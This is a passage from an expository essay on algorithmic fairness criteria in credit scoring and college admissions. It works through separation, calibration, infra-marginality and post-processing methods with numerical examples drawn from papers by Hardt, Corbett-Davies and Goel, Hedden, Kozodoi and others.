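They still do not show that admission is always a benefit, because they are averages, and an average gain can hide losses. Suppose that 70% of a group graduate if a selective college admits them and 66% if it does not. Admission might help 4% of them and harm nobody, or help 10% and harm 6%. Data on who graduated from each kind of college cannot distinguish the two cases, because no student attends both. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) makes explicit the assumption that an intervention never turns a success into a failure. Under that assumption, one can work out what share of each group the intervention helps, and so compare error rates among the people it would help. Without it, the data give only a range of possible values. The paper considers the assumption reasonable for programmes that provide an extra benefit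 or resource.

The benefit of admission also varied between groups. Bleemer compared applicants just above and just below Berkeley's admission cutoff who did not qualify for affirmative action. Those just below it went to other universities and ended up with similar degrees and wages to those just above it, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some benefit from admission. Most had good alternatives, so a place at Berkeley may have been worth little to them. Applicants who got in through affirmative action gained more, so giving each group the same number of places would not have benefited the groups equally.

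The California evidence supports a weaker condition than the one Kozodoi and colleagues rely on. Applicants whom affirmative action helped to admit usually benefited from a place at a more selective college. It is unknown whether those who never graduated benefited, but the always-preferred condition must hold for them if it is to distinguish admission from lending.

### What the Supreme Court ruled out

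American colleges can no longer set a different cutoff for each race, whichever side's conclusion they accept. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the guarantee of equal protection. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if the colleges tie it to that person's character or abilities.

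If groups M and N were races, the college could not lower group N's cutoff to give each group 200 places, or adjust cutoffs by race to equalize error rates. It could still calculate the error rates afterwards. Statistics played a large part in the case. Dong and colleagues note that statistical models of applicants' chances of admission were used to test for bias.

### Loans that resemble admission

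With any kind of finance, the terms determine whether a bad outcome leaves the recipient worse off than if the lender had refused.

| Kind of finance | Position of a recipient who fails | Like admission? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Keeps the money and owes nothing | Yes |
| Loan forgiven if the borrower fails | Owes nothing | Yes, if the failure leaves no mark on their credit record |
| Loan forgiven only if the borrower succeeds | Owes the debt | No |
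| Subsidized loan | Owes a cheaper debt | Partly |
| Ordinary loan | Owes the debt and has a default on record | No |

Suppose a state cancels a student's loan after five years of teaching in a rural school. Students who finish their training and take the job have in effect received a grant. Those who drop out would count as false positives, and for them the programme is as risky as any other loan because they still have to repay the debt.

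A subsidized loan is easier to repay because it costs less, but a default still does damage. Subsidized loans resemble college admission mainly because they are scarce. If a government has money for 400 cheap loans, each loan to someone who will default leaves one fewer for someone who would repay. The limit on the two error rates then applies to the lender as well as the college.

Almost everyone would prefer to receive a grant, but independence is not always the right test for awarding grants, because the outcome that matters may be need. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a college gives out financial aid, and the "positive" applicants are students who would otherwise struggle to pay for their studies. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another are in this position, and that the college has 400 grants. Independence gives each group 200 grants, which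 is enough for every student in need in the second group but leaves at least 400 without one in the first. Separation would give students in need the same chance of a grant in both groups. If the college could identify them perfectly, it would award 300 grants to the first group and 100 to the second.

A bank that makes ordinary loans and also runs a hardship fund could use separation for both. For the loans it would compare groups among the applicants who would repay, and for the fund among those who need the money. Independence would suit the fund only if greater need did not give an applicant a stronger claim, or if the bank could not measure need reliably.

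## The objection that error rates reflect the spread of risk

A lender can treat all applicants of equal risk alike and still have unequal error rates across groups, because those rates depend on how many safe and risky applicants each group contains. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, consider this a basic flaw in criteria such as separation. They think a lender should usually estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as it can and then apply one cutoff to everyone.

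### One cutoff, two sets of error rates

Suppose a lender can distinguish only two kinds of applicant. Safe applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and risky applicants have a 60% chance. The lender breaks even at a 70% chance, so it approves the safe applicants and refuses the risky ones. Groups J and K each have 1,000 applicants. Half of the applicants in group J are safe, but only a fifth of those in group K are.

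| | Group J | Group K |
|---|---|---|
| Safe applicants, all approved | 500 (450 repay, 50 default) | 200 (180 repay, 20 default) |
| Risky applicants, all refused | 500 (300 would repay, 200 would default) | 800 (480 would repay, 320 would default) |
| True positive rate | 450 of 750, or 60% | 180 of 660, or 27% |
| False positive rate | 50 of 250, or 20% | 20 of 340, or 6% |

The lender ignores group membership, approving every safe applicant and rejecting every risky one. Yet an applicant who would repay is more than twice as likely to get a loan in group J as in group K, because most of the applicants in group K who would repay are risky.

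Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The margin is the point where the decision changes from refusal to approval. To test whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard, one would compare the riskiest applicants it approves in each. An error rate also counts people far from the margin, so it depends on both the lender's standard and the make-up of the group. Group K's low true positive rate could mean that the lender demands more of group K, or only that the group has fewer safe applicants. The same problem has long affected tests for discrimination in human decisions.

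Corbett-Davies and Goel also defend the single cutoff for its results, arguing that if the costs and benefits of a loan are the same for everyone, a well-chosen cutoff approves or denies each applicant according to which is better for that applicant. They add that most of a loan's gains and losses fall on the borrower and the borrower's community, so the same cutoff is best for each group taken separately.

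They accept that there are exceptions. Costs may differ between people, a lender may not have enough capital for every good applicant, and different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. But they see no reason to expect equalizing error rates would lead to the right standards.

### What separation would require in this case

Suppose the lender gains $30 on each good loan and loses $70 on each bad one. On average, it then earns $20 per loan to safe applicants and would lose $10 per loan to risky ones. With its single cutoff, it makes $14,000 from the two groups.

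The lender cannot give group K a true positive rate of 60% with a false positive rate of 20%, because it cannot identify that group's repayers well enough. The most profitable way to satisfy separation is to refuse 245 of group J's safe applicants by lottery and approve 37 of group K's risky ones. Both groups then have a true positive rate of about 31% and a false positive rate of about 10%, and profit falls to about $8,700.

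The 245 people who lose their loans had a 90% chance of repaying, and the 37 who gain loans have a 60% chance. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a loan to someone with a 60% chance lowers their credit score by 15 points on average. On those assumptions, separation leaves both groups worse off, which is the kind of harm Corbett-Davies and Goel warn about.

They found a similar effect in the COMPAS records from Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk of violent reoffending is above 25%, the best way to detain the same share of harmless defendants in each group is to use cutoffs of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but it later describes white defendants as facing the stricter cutoff, and only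 that order would equalise the shares.) The court would then jail some white defendants who should be released, and release some black defendants whose likely victims live in their own communities.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also closed the gap by making the predictions worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average risk. This moved people below the 25% cutoff, so the share of harmless black defendants who were detained fell. The two groups' shares matched only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.57 instead of 0.76, and by then the people detained were no longer the riskiest.

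### Hedden's coins

In these examples, the groups have different rates of repayment or rearrest. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a case where the underlying rates are equal and separation still fails.

Each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins are biased, and each carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict how each coin will land, and the obvious method is to predict heads if the chance on the label is above 50%. In the table, the coins are assumed to land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

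| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The error rates differ because most of the coins in room A are easy to predict, while all of those in room B have close to even odds. Nobody gets a worse prediction because of their room, and no other method would predict better. Hedden concludes that a fair prediction does not have to satisfy separation. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the example rules out all except calibration within each group as requirements of fairness.

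Hedden concludes only that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves and do not prove unfairness, though they may still be evidence of it. The argument is also mainly about predictions, and a decision based on a fair prediction can be unfair for other reasons.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Tossing a coin a thousand times reveals its bias, but a lender cannot watch the same person take out the same loan a thousand times, so it has to predict from other people's behaviour. Hertweck and her co-authors accept Hedden's argument for coins, but say that separation might still be necessary for predictions made this way.

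This is a real difference, but the reply does not explain why using other people's data would make equal error rates necessary. Hedden also has a version without coins, in which loan applicants are assigned to two rooms at random. Any well-calibrated method of predicting defaults may have different error rates in the two rooms, but it has not wronged anyone because of their room.

A better reply is that random assignment rarely produces large gaps in error rates between large groups. With 20 people in each room, one room may get most of the clear cases. With 20,000 in each, the two rooms would have nearly the same mix of risks and therefore nearly the same error rates. A large gap between large groups of real borrowers must have some cause other than chance. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, affect people's behaviour and the information that a predictor uses.

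### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues specifically against equal false positive rates. Long counts as a false positive anyone who wrongly bears a burden, such as an applicant who is refused a loan but would have repaid it, so in lending the argument applies to equal true positive rates. Long questions the common view that calibration and equal error rates are two kinds of fairness that a designer must trade off. That view assumes both measures capture something important.

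One of Long's arguments compares credit applicants to students in different sections of a course. If every section applies the same standard, a student has no reason to prefer the section with fewer mistaken grades, because their own grade would be the same there. Likewise, a risky applicant in group K who would have repaid gains nothing from belonging to group J, because the lender would refuse the same person in either group.

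The argument works only if the lender's estimate of the applicant's risk would stay the same in the other group. If the lender bases that estimate partly on group membership or a proxy for it, the applicant has a reason to prefer the other group. The same is true if the lender has better data on group J and would have recognized the applicant as a good risk there.

Long also objects that requiring equal false positive rates can lead to implausible recommendations. In a hypothetical case from Corbett-Davies and Goel, prosecutors start to enforce minor drug laws that mostly affect black people, and the courts release the new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. The share of harmless black defendants who are detained falls, although the policy has arguably hurt black people and helped no one already in jail. In lending, if another 200 safe applicants from group K applied, the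 group's true positive rate would rise from 27% to 43% without any change for the original 1,000. Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly.

### What a gap is evidence of

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, agrees that unequal errors are not unfair in themselves but treats them as a reason for suspicion. Her measure is the ratio of false positives to false negatives. The lender approves one defaulter for every six repayers it refuses in group J, but one for every 24 in group K. Hellman would ask whether the underlying data are biased, or whether the lender is adding to an earlier injustice.

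Biased data would undermine the claim that the lender treats equal risks alike. Hellman gives an example from *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state pointed out that police arrested more young men for drunk driving. Justice Brennan replied that police might arrest reckless young men but escort young women home, so the arrest figures could exaggerate the difference in drunk driving. Similarly, if creditors are more likely to report late payments by group K, some applicants in that group with an estimated 60% chance of repaying may really have a 75% chance. A single cutoff of 70% would then hold group K to a higher standard.

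Hellman also denies that equal predictive accuracy determines what is fair. Accuracy matters to what we should believe, but a decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A doctor may treat a baby for rabies after a bat is found in the house, even though infection is very unlikely, because an untreated infection is fatal. Hellman therefore gives equal error rates priority over equal predictive accuracy.

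Corbett-Davies and Goel could reply that the cutoff already accounts for the costs. The lender in the example gives a default and a forgone repayment the same weights in both groups, and the error ratios still differ. Hellman's measure would raise suspicion even in this example, which assumes accurate data. The measure is useful for deciding which lenders to investigate, but the investigation may find nothing wrong.

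### Risk depends on what the lender knows

The objection assumes that each applicant has a particular risk and that the lender only has to treat equal risks alike. But a risk estimate depends on the information used to make it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the share of a group's members who repay determines the group's average risk, but that the spread around that average depends on the features used for prediction.

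In the table below, only the lender's information changes. The applicants and their outcomes stay the same, the lender always uses a cutoff of 70%, and its estimates are always correct on average.

| What the lender can distinguish | True and false positive rates, group J | True and false positive rates, group K |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group averages, 75% and 66% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Safe and risky applicants, 90% and 60% | 60% and 20% | 27% and 6% |
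| Also two halves of group K's risky applicants, 80% and 40% | 60% and 20% | 76% and 29% |

With the poorest information, the lender refuses everyone in group K, including 200 people with a 90% chance of repaying. With the best information, group K's repayers are approved at a higher rate than group J's. In each row, the lender applies the same standard to everyone's estimated risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that deliberately scores applicants only by postcode, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If black applicants live mainly in areas with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them with a perfectly calibrated score. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. They consider it discrimination because the bank turns away creditworthy people it could have identified, and loses profit by doing so.

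The proposed remedy is to estimate risk from all the available data. A bank that ignores the credit histories in its files clearly fails this requirement, but it is less clear how the requirement applies to a lender that never collected useful data on group K. If the lender built its application form around the kinds of income and account that are common in group J, it has no better data to use, and its single cutoff meets the requirement.

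Using all the data can also mean using group membership itself, which Corbett-Davies and Goel favour where it makes predictions more accurate. In Broward County, less than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. But a lender could use the same reasoning to mark applicants down for belonging to a group that defaults more often.

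### Two causal stories with the same statistics

A score's results cannot always show whether the score marks people down for their group. Hardt and colleagues prove this with the two cases described earlier, one about the languages an applicant speaks at home and the other about income.

Half of the applicants are in group +1 and half are in group −1. In both scenarios, 88% of group +1 and 12% of group −1 repay.

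In the profiling case, the lender sees each applicant's financial record, a number that averages +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters, with the same random variation in both groups. The lender also knows which languages the applicant speaks at home, and these reveal the group. To get the most accurate score, the lender adds one point to the record of everyone in the first group and subtracts one from the record of everyone in the second.

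**Income.** The lender sees only a measure of income, which directly determines the chance of repaying:

P(repay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × income))

Group membership affects repayment only through income. The most accurate score is simply the income measure.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of incomes to match that of the scores in the profiling story. In the first group, incomes vary around +2 for 88% of people and around 0 for the other 12%. In the second, they vary around 0 for 12% of people and around −2 for the other 88%.

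| | Profiling | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | Financial record + group | Income |
| Best score that satisfies separation | Financial record | Income − group |

An applicant from the second group with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of repaying in both stories. In the profiling story, the applicant has a financial record of +1, like a typical repayer, but the lender subtracted a point because of the languages spoken at home. In the income story, the applicant's income measure is 0 and the lender subtracted nothing. To satisfy separation, the lender raises the score to +1 in both stories. It does this by ignoring languages in the profiling story and by adding a point for membership of the second group in the income story.

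The statistics are identical in both stories, so the most accurate score violates separation and satisfies calibration in both. Separation therefore rules out a score that reflects only income, while calibration allows one that penalizes people for the languages they speak.

Even with access to the features, an investigator needs outside knowledge because the data are consistent with either causal explanation. For example, it would help to know whether people become more likely to repay when their incomes rise.

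### Hinsch's single criterion

Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that a single formal criterion, equal predictive values, is enough for procedural fairness. This criterion is sufficiency applied to the lender's decisions. Hinsch defended separation, or equal error rates, in 2023 but now calls that a mistake.

Requiring a single criterion would keep companies from choosing whichever one suits their business. Hinsch expects this "fairness shopping" if regulators accept either equal error rates or equal predictive values. The two are incompatible except in trivial cases, as *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* also notes.

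Hinsch first argues that although 73% of repayers in group K are refused, a lender cannot apply that figure to an individual, because it does not know who is a repayer. Before the decision, an applicant has a 48% chance of being a repayer whom the lender will refuse. Once the lender has refused the applicant, the chance that it made a mistake is 60%. Hinsch prefers the 60% figure because it is based on all the evidence, including the refusal.

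An applicant might object that they know they will repay. Hinsch considers a similar objection from an airline passenger who knows he has no bomb, and replies that security staff cannot always be expected to act on what only the passenger knows. The objection is even weaker in lending, because a bank may predict repayment better than its customers can.

Hinsch also argues that error rates are hard to interpret on their own. A gap between groups may reflect only a difference in their repayment rates, so it indicates unfair treatment only if the predictive values differ too.

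Groups J and K pass Hinsch's test because, in both groups, 90% of approved applicants repay and 60% of refused applicants would have repaid. But the coins fail it, since predictions of heads are correct 75% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B, although the method treats everybody alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to both equal predictive values and equal error rates because both measures average over people far from the margin. If group K's safe applicants had a 75% chance of repaying instead of 90%, the lender would still approve them at a cutoff of 70%, but the predictive values would no longer match.

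Hinsch allows some tolerance in the comparison, but that does not answer the objection when the gap is as large as 15 percentage points. Infra-marginality therefore counts against Hinsch's criterion as much as against separation. This objection does not apply to calibration, but a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate, as the postcode example shows.

Hinsch still treats unequal error rates as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares out benefits and burdens. If a fair procedure leaves few women in senior management, that may be unjust even though no employer discriminated. Hinsch also asks whether the burden on each person is proportionate. A low credit rating because of frequent moves may harm someone with a low income far more than a well-paid professional. On this view, the 480 repayers refused in group K could have a complaint about justice even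 if no one discriminated against them.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that any such statistic can settle the matter. He co-wrote the textbook that popularized the name "separation", but now says that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He thinks one has to study the organizations that use the algorithms.

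### Who should bear the uncertainty?

Hardt and colleagues offer an argument for separation that does not depend on treating unequal error rates as proof of discrimination. The lender refuses 480 repayers in group K because it cannot distinguish them from 320 defaulters. With a single cutoff, those repayers bear much of the burden of the lender's lack of information, although they can do little about it. Separation shifts some of that burden to the lender, which can invest in better data.

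The incentive can be strong. Suppose the lender could buy data that split group K's risky applicants into two halves, one with an 80% chance of repaying and the other with a 40% chance. Under a single cutoff, the data would raise the lender's profit from $14,000 to $18,000. Under separation, the data would raise it from about $8,700 to about $16,700, and so would be worth almost twice as much.

The difference arises because separation forces the lender to act as if its predictions for every group were only as accurate as those for the group it predicts worst. Poor data on group K therefore also reduce the lender's profit from group J. Hardt and colleagues point out that without such a rule, learning to assess a small group properly may not be worth the expense.

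But better data may not exist. If the risky applicants in group K differ from one another only in who will later fall ill or lose a job, the lender will continue to lose money because of uncertainty it cannot remove. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that unequal error rates do not show that a group has worse data. Their COMPAS predictions were slightly more accurate for black defendants than for white defendants, despite the large gap in error rates.

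Separation harms some applicants as well as the lender. In the example, the lender refuses 245 safe applicants in group J by lottery. These applicants have no more control over the lender's data on group K than the repayers in group K do.

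## How lenders can equalize error rates, and what it costs

The lender in the last example satisfied separation by using a lottery to refuse some safe applicants. The lottery comes from a method that Hardt and colleagues proposed together with the criterion. The method is a form of post-processing, which means the lender keeps its finished model and changes only how it turns scores into decisions. To set it up, the lender needs summary counts of past scores and outcomes in each group. It then needs only each new applicant's score and group, though the law may not allow it to use the group.

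### Group cutoffs and a lottery

Suppose groups A and B have as many repayers and defaulters as before, but the score now predicts repayment better in group A. The lender still gains $18 on each loan that is repaid and loses $82 on each default.

| Group | Cutoff | True positive rate | False positive rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 75% | 10% | $11,330 |
| A | 640 | 88% | 20% | $12,616 |
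| A | 560 | 95% | 50% | $11,290 |
| B | 660 | 66% | 10% | $5,856 |
| B | 620 | 80% | 20% | $5,160 |
| B | 540 | 90% | 50% | −$960 |

With no fairness rule, the lender would choose 640 for group A and 660 for group B and make $18,472. A repayer would then have an 88% chance of a loan in group A and a 66% chance in group B. To satisfy separation instead, it takes four steps:

1. **Draw each group's ROC curve.** The lender plots the rows of the table, joins them with straight lines and extends the lines to the corners where it approves nobody and everybody. Group A's curve lies above group B's all the way between the corners.
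2. **Find the region under all the curves.** Within a group, the lender can reach any point on the curve, and any point between the curve and the diagonal by making some decisions at random. It cannot reach a point above the curve, because the score is not accurate enough. Separation puts both groups at the same point, which must therefore lie under both curves. Here that means under group B's.
3. **Choose the most profitable point.** The groups have 1,600 repayers and 400 defaulters between them. Each percentage point on the true positive rate adds 16 good loans, worth $288, and each point on the false positive rate adds four bad loans, which cost $328. The best point in the region has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, for a profit of $16,480.
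4. **Reach that point in each group.** In group B, a cutoff of 620 does it. No single cutoff does it in group A, so the lender uses two. It approves everyone above 700, refuses everyone below 560, and approves a random quarter of the people in between.

The lottery works because a random mix of two cutoffs gives error rates on the straight line between the error rates of the two cutoffs. In group A, 675 repayers and 10 defaulters score above 700, and another 180 repayers and 40 defaulters score between the cutoffs. The lottery approves a quarter of this second set, which is 45 repayers and 10 defaulters. The lender therefore approves 720 of the 900 repayers and 20 of the 100 defaulters, the required 80% and 20%.

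Separation costs this lender about 11% of its profit and produces decisions that would be hard to explain to a customer. For example, an applicant in group A with a score of 690 will probably be refused, while another in the same group with a score of 570 has a one in four chance of a loan.

Hardt and colleagues also give a version for a lender that has only a model's yes-or-no decisions. That lender can only overturn some decisions at random, so it chooses four numbers: the chance of a loan after a "yes" and after a "no" in each group. A score carries more information, so equalizing error rates with one usually costs less.

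### Why equal opportunity needs no lottery

As a lender lowers a group's cutoff, the group's true positive rate rises from 0% to 100%. If scores are finely graded, the lender can reach any true positive rate in each group by choosing the right cutoff. One cutoff per group is therefore enough for equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Separation also requires equal false positive rates, and single cutoffs can equalize both rates only where the groups' ROC curves meet.

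In the example, a cutoff between 640 and 700 approves 80% of group A's repayers and only about 14 of its defaulters. With a cutoff of 620 for group B, this satisfies equal opportunity and earns the lender about $17,000. Under separation, the lender must approve six more defaulters in group A without approving any more repayers.

The lender must classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group", as Hardt and colleagues put it, because it can always make its decisions about group A less accurate but cannot make the score more accurate for group B. With several groups, the best attainable rates follow whichever group's ROC curve is lowest at each point. If the curves cross, one group may set the limit for a cautious lender and another for a generous one.

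Allowing a small difference between the groups' error rates can reduce the cost and make the lottery unnecessary. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, show how to find the best decisions for any chosen limit on that difference. If the limit is five percentage points, the lender can keep approving 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group B, and use a single cutoff in group A that approves 85% of repayers and about 18% of defaulters. Its profit is then about $17,500, so the tolerance halves the cost of separation. In this example, approximate separation costs less than exact equal opportunity.

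### When adjusting a finished model works well

Hardt and colleagues prove that training a model without regard to fairness and correcting it afterwards loses nothing if the score is the best possible estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying. Any rule that satisfies separation, however complicated, can be converted into one that depends only on the score and the group. The new rule replaces each applicant's file with that of a random person from the same group with the same chance of repaying, then applies the original rule to that file. The error rates do not change, because the two people are equally likely to repay. Post-processing already searches through all rules that depend only on the score and the group, so it can match the original rule's error rates.

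Real scores fall short of this ideal, but the proof extends to scores that come close. Suppose that, in every group and at every cutoff, the shares of repayers and defaulters above the cutoff are within *d* of their values under the ideal score. If the worst mistake costs 1, post-processing costs at most 2√2 × *d* more per applicant than the best possible rule. If *d* is 0.01, the extra cost is less than 0.03.

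Post-processing can fail badly if the model's predictions leave out useful information. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, construct an extreme case. Half of all applicants repay. Group membership alone predicts the outcome correctly 95% of the time, and a second feature, which is unrelated to group among applicants with the same outcome, does so 90% of the time. A yes-or-no model trained to make the fewest mistakes will use only group membership. Post-processing must then remove the effect of group, which leaves random decisions that are wrong half the time. A lender that used the second feature from the start would satisfy separation and be right 90% of the time.

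A full probability score would avoid the problem because it would still reflect the second feature. But Woodworth and colleagues show that the same failure can occur with scores if the model is limited to a few features. They conclude that a lender should account for separation during training. Their procedure uses half of the data to train a model with roughly equal error rates and the other half to correct any remaining difference between groups.

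### Penalties and adversaries

The simplest way to do this is to add a penalty. A model normally learns by reducing its prediction error. With a penalty, it reduces

prediction error + *λ* × unfairness

where *λ* sets how much the lender is willing to give up in accuracy. At zero, the model ignores fairness. As *λ* rises, the model accepts worse predictions in return for smaller differences between groups.

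Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, propose a penalty for credit scores that covers every possible cutoff. For repayers, it measures the difference between the groups' approval rates at each cutoff and averages these differences to give what statisticians call a Wasserstein distance. It then does the same for defaulters and adds the two averages. The researchers object to setting separate cutoffs for each group because lenders often change their cutoffs as funds or attitudes to risk change, and decisions that satisfy separation at one cutoff may violate it at another. Their penalty brings the groups' score distributions closer together but does not guarantee equal error rates at any particular cutoff.

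In a simulation of 10,000 applicants with six features, one feature was typically lower in the smaller group and also predicted default. As the penalty increased, the model put less and less weight on this feature, while the other weights changed relatively little. The model therefore moved towards separation by relying less on information that predicted repayment.

Kozodoi and colleagues describe a method that uses two neural networks. The first predicts repayment, and the second, called the adversary, uses that prediction and the true outcome to predict the applicant's group. Training rewards the first network for good predictions and penalizes it when the adversary predicts the group well. Because the adversary already has the true outcome as an input, a prediction that reveals the group only through repayment doesn't improve its accuracy. The first network is therefore penalized only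 for revealing information about the group beyond what the outcome reveals, which is what separation forbids.

These methods need information about groups for training, but the finished model can often assess applicants without it. However, the lender has to replace its model. Kozodoi and colleagues note that this can be expensive and may require a regulator's approval, whereas post-processing can be added to a scorecard already in use.

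### The FICO study

Hardt and colleagues tested post-processing on the 2003 credit scores described earlier, comparing Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers. They cite a sample of 301,536 scores, but Responsibly's *Demo*, which reworks the data for users of a fairness toolkit, counts only 174,047 people in the four groups. The data contain only the distribution of scores in each group and the share of people at each score who did not default, with no individual records.

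The hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of repaying. The most profitable policy sets a separate cutoff for each group at the score where 82% of that group repay. The other policies earn less:

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs that maximize profit | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
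| Independence | 69.8% |

Separation costs nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because the lender can no longer use the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers, so it lends more cautiously. As a result, people in all four groups who would repay a loan find it slightly harder to get one than they would under equal opportunity.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account instead of on the new loan, partly because this made the difference between separation and equal opportunity easier to see. They also treated the data as an exact description of the population. A real lender would have to estimate the curves from a sample and apply its cutoffs to new applicants. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an illustration of how the criteria work on old scores.

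### Eight methods on seven sets of loan data

Kozodoi and colleagues ran a more realistic test on seven sets of loan data, each with 1,000 to 307,511 applicants and a default rate between 4% and 33%. They compared people under 25 with everyone else. They trained and adjusted the models on 60% of each data set and measured the results on the other 40%. The table shows the average change relative to a model with no fairness rule. A negative number in the last column means the measured gap in error rates became smaller.

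| Method | What it does | Profit | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Resamples the training data to weaken the link between group and repayment | −23.0% | −61.2% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the applicants' data so that they reveal less about the group | −10.6% | −4.5% |
| Prejudice remover | Penalizes predictions that reveal the group | −4.3% | −9.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model against an adversary | −13.9% | −3.0% |
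| Meta fair algorithm | Limits the ratio between the groups' rates during training | −7.3% | +20.9% |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group | −30.7% | −74.6% |
| Equalized odds method | Applies Hardt and colleagues' post-processing | −59.7% | +11.1% |
| Platt scaling | Recalibrates the score in each group | −27.0% | +108.5% |

Some of these methods are designed for other criteria. Platt scaling, which is meant to achieve sufficiency, unsurprisingly widened the gap in error rates. The prejudice remover is designed for independence, but it reduced the gap slightly and kept the most profit. Kozodoi and colleagues consider the prejudice remover the best training-time method and reject option classification the best post-processing method.

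They also looked for the most profitable model at each level of fairness, regardless of method. Bringing the gap below 0.2 cost 4.91% of profit on average, or less than one cent per euro lent. Removing it completely cost more than 35%. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level quite cheaply.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a gap of 0.2 means 20 percentage points, and the ordinary models already averaged less than that on three of the seven data sets. The second figure doesn't quite show what separation costs, because the measure of separation can be zero when two gaps in opposite directions cancel.

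Their definition of profit also makes refusals look more expensive than they would in a lender's accounts. When the model refuses someone who would have repaid, they leave out the interest the loan would have earned and then subtract the same amount as a missed opportunity. In the running example, the original decisions about group A make $11,320. Under this definition, the profit would be $8,080, because the 180 refused repayers would count as a loss of $3,240. The percentages are useful for comparing methods, but a lender should not expect its reported profit to fall by the same percentages.

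### Why the equalized odds method did so badly

Surprisingly, the one method designed to equalize both error rates left them further apart on average. Results varied widely between data sets, with the measured gap falling on four and rising on three. It dropped from 0.41 to 0.04 on one set of 50,000 applicants, but more than doubled on Taiwanese credit card data, from 0.09 to 0.19. Profit on the Taiwanese data went from 6.4 cents per euro to a loss of 0.8 cents, which accounts for a good part of the 60% average fall in profit. On British data, profit rose slightly.

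Small samples may be one reason. Kozodoi and colleagues fitted each post-processing method to a fifth of the training data at a time. In a data set of 150,000 people, of whom 2% were under 25, this leaves about 360 young applicants in each fifth. If they defaulted at the overall rate of 7%, the method had to estimate the false positive rate for young people from about 25 defaulters. But the gap shrank on the German data, where the samples were much smaller, so sample size cannot be the whole explanation.

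The method may also have used yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. On the data set of 150,000, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.85 to 0.59, as one would expect if the software discarded most of the information in the score. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the version with group cutoffs.

The German data cover only 1,000 loans, made between 1973 and 1975 according to Cruz and Hardt. Szepannek and Lübke (2021) report in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* that the version used in decades of credit research contained errors, and they use a corrected one.

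### Independence and separation on the same data

Kozodoi and colleagues found that independence and separation almost always rose and fell together. When they ranked the models by each measure, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.95. They infer that a lender needs to track only one of the two, and they recommend separation.

Part of this agreement may come from the formulas. Let *T* be the difference between the groups' true positive rates and *F* the difference between their false positive rates, both with their plus or minus signs. As noted earlier, their measure of separation works out to

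½ × |*T* + *F*|

Their measure of independence is the difference in approval rates. If both groups repay at the same rate *r*, it equals

|*r* × *T* + (1 − *r*) × *F*|

Both formulas add the same two differences and differ only in the weights. The formulas are identical if half of each group repays. A model that favours older applicants among both repayers and defaulters will score badly on both measures, but a model whose two differences cancel can score well on both.

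When the groups repay at different rates, the difference in approval rates includes an extra component that separation permits. The two criteria may still agree closely for younger and older borrowers. Ranking the models by the larger of |*T*| and |*F*| would test this better.

### A fairer comparison of methods

Cruz and Hardt argue that many studies have made post-processing look worse than it is. These studies usually require post-processing to equalize error rates exactly, while allowing other methods to leave a gap. They also compare methods that start from different models, so one method can perform better only because its underlying score is more accurate. Both problems affect Kozodoi and colleagues' comparison, in which the equalized odds method has no setting that allows a gap and the training-time methods replace the original models.

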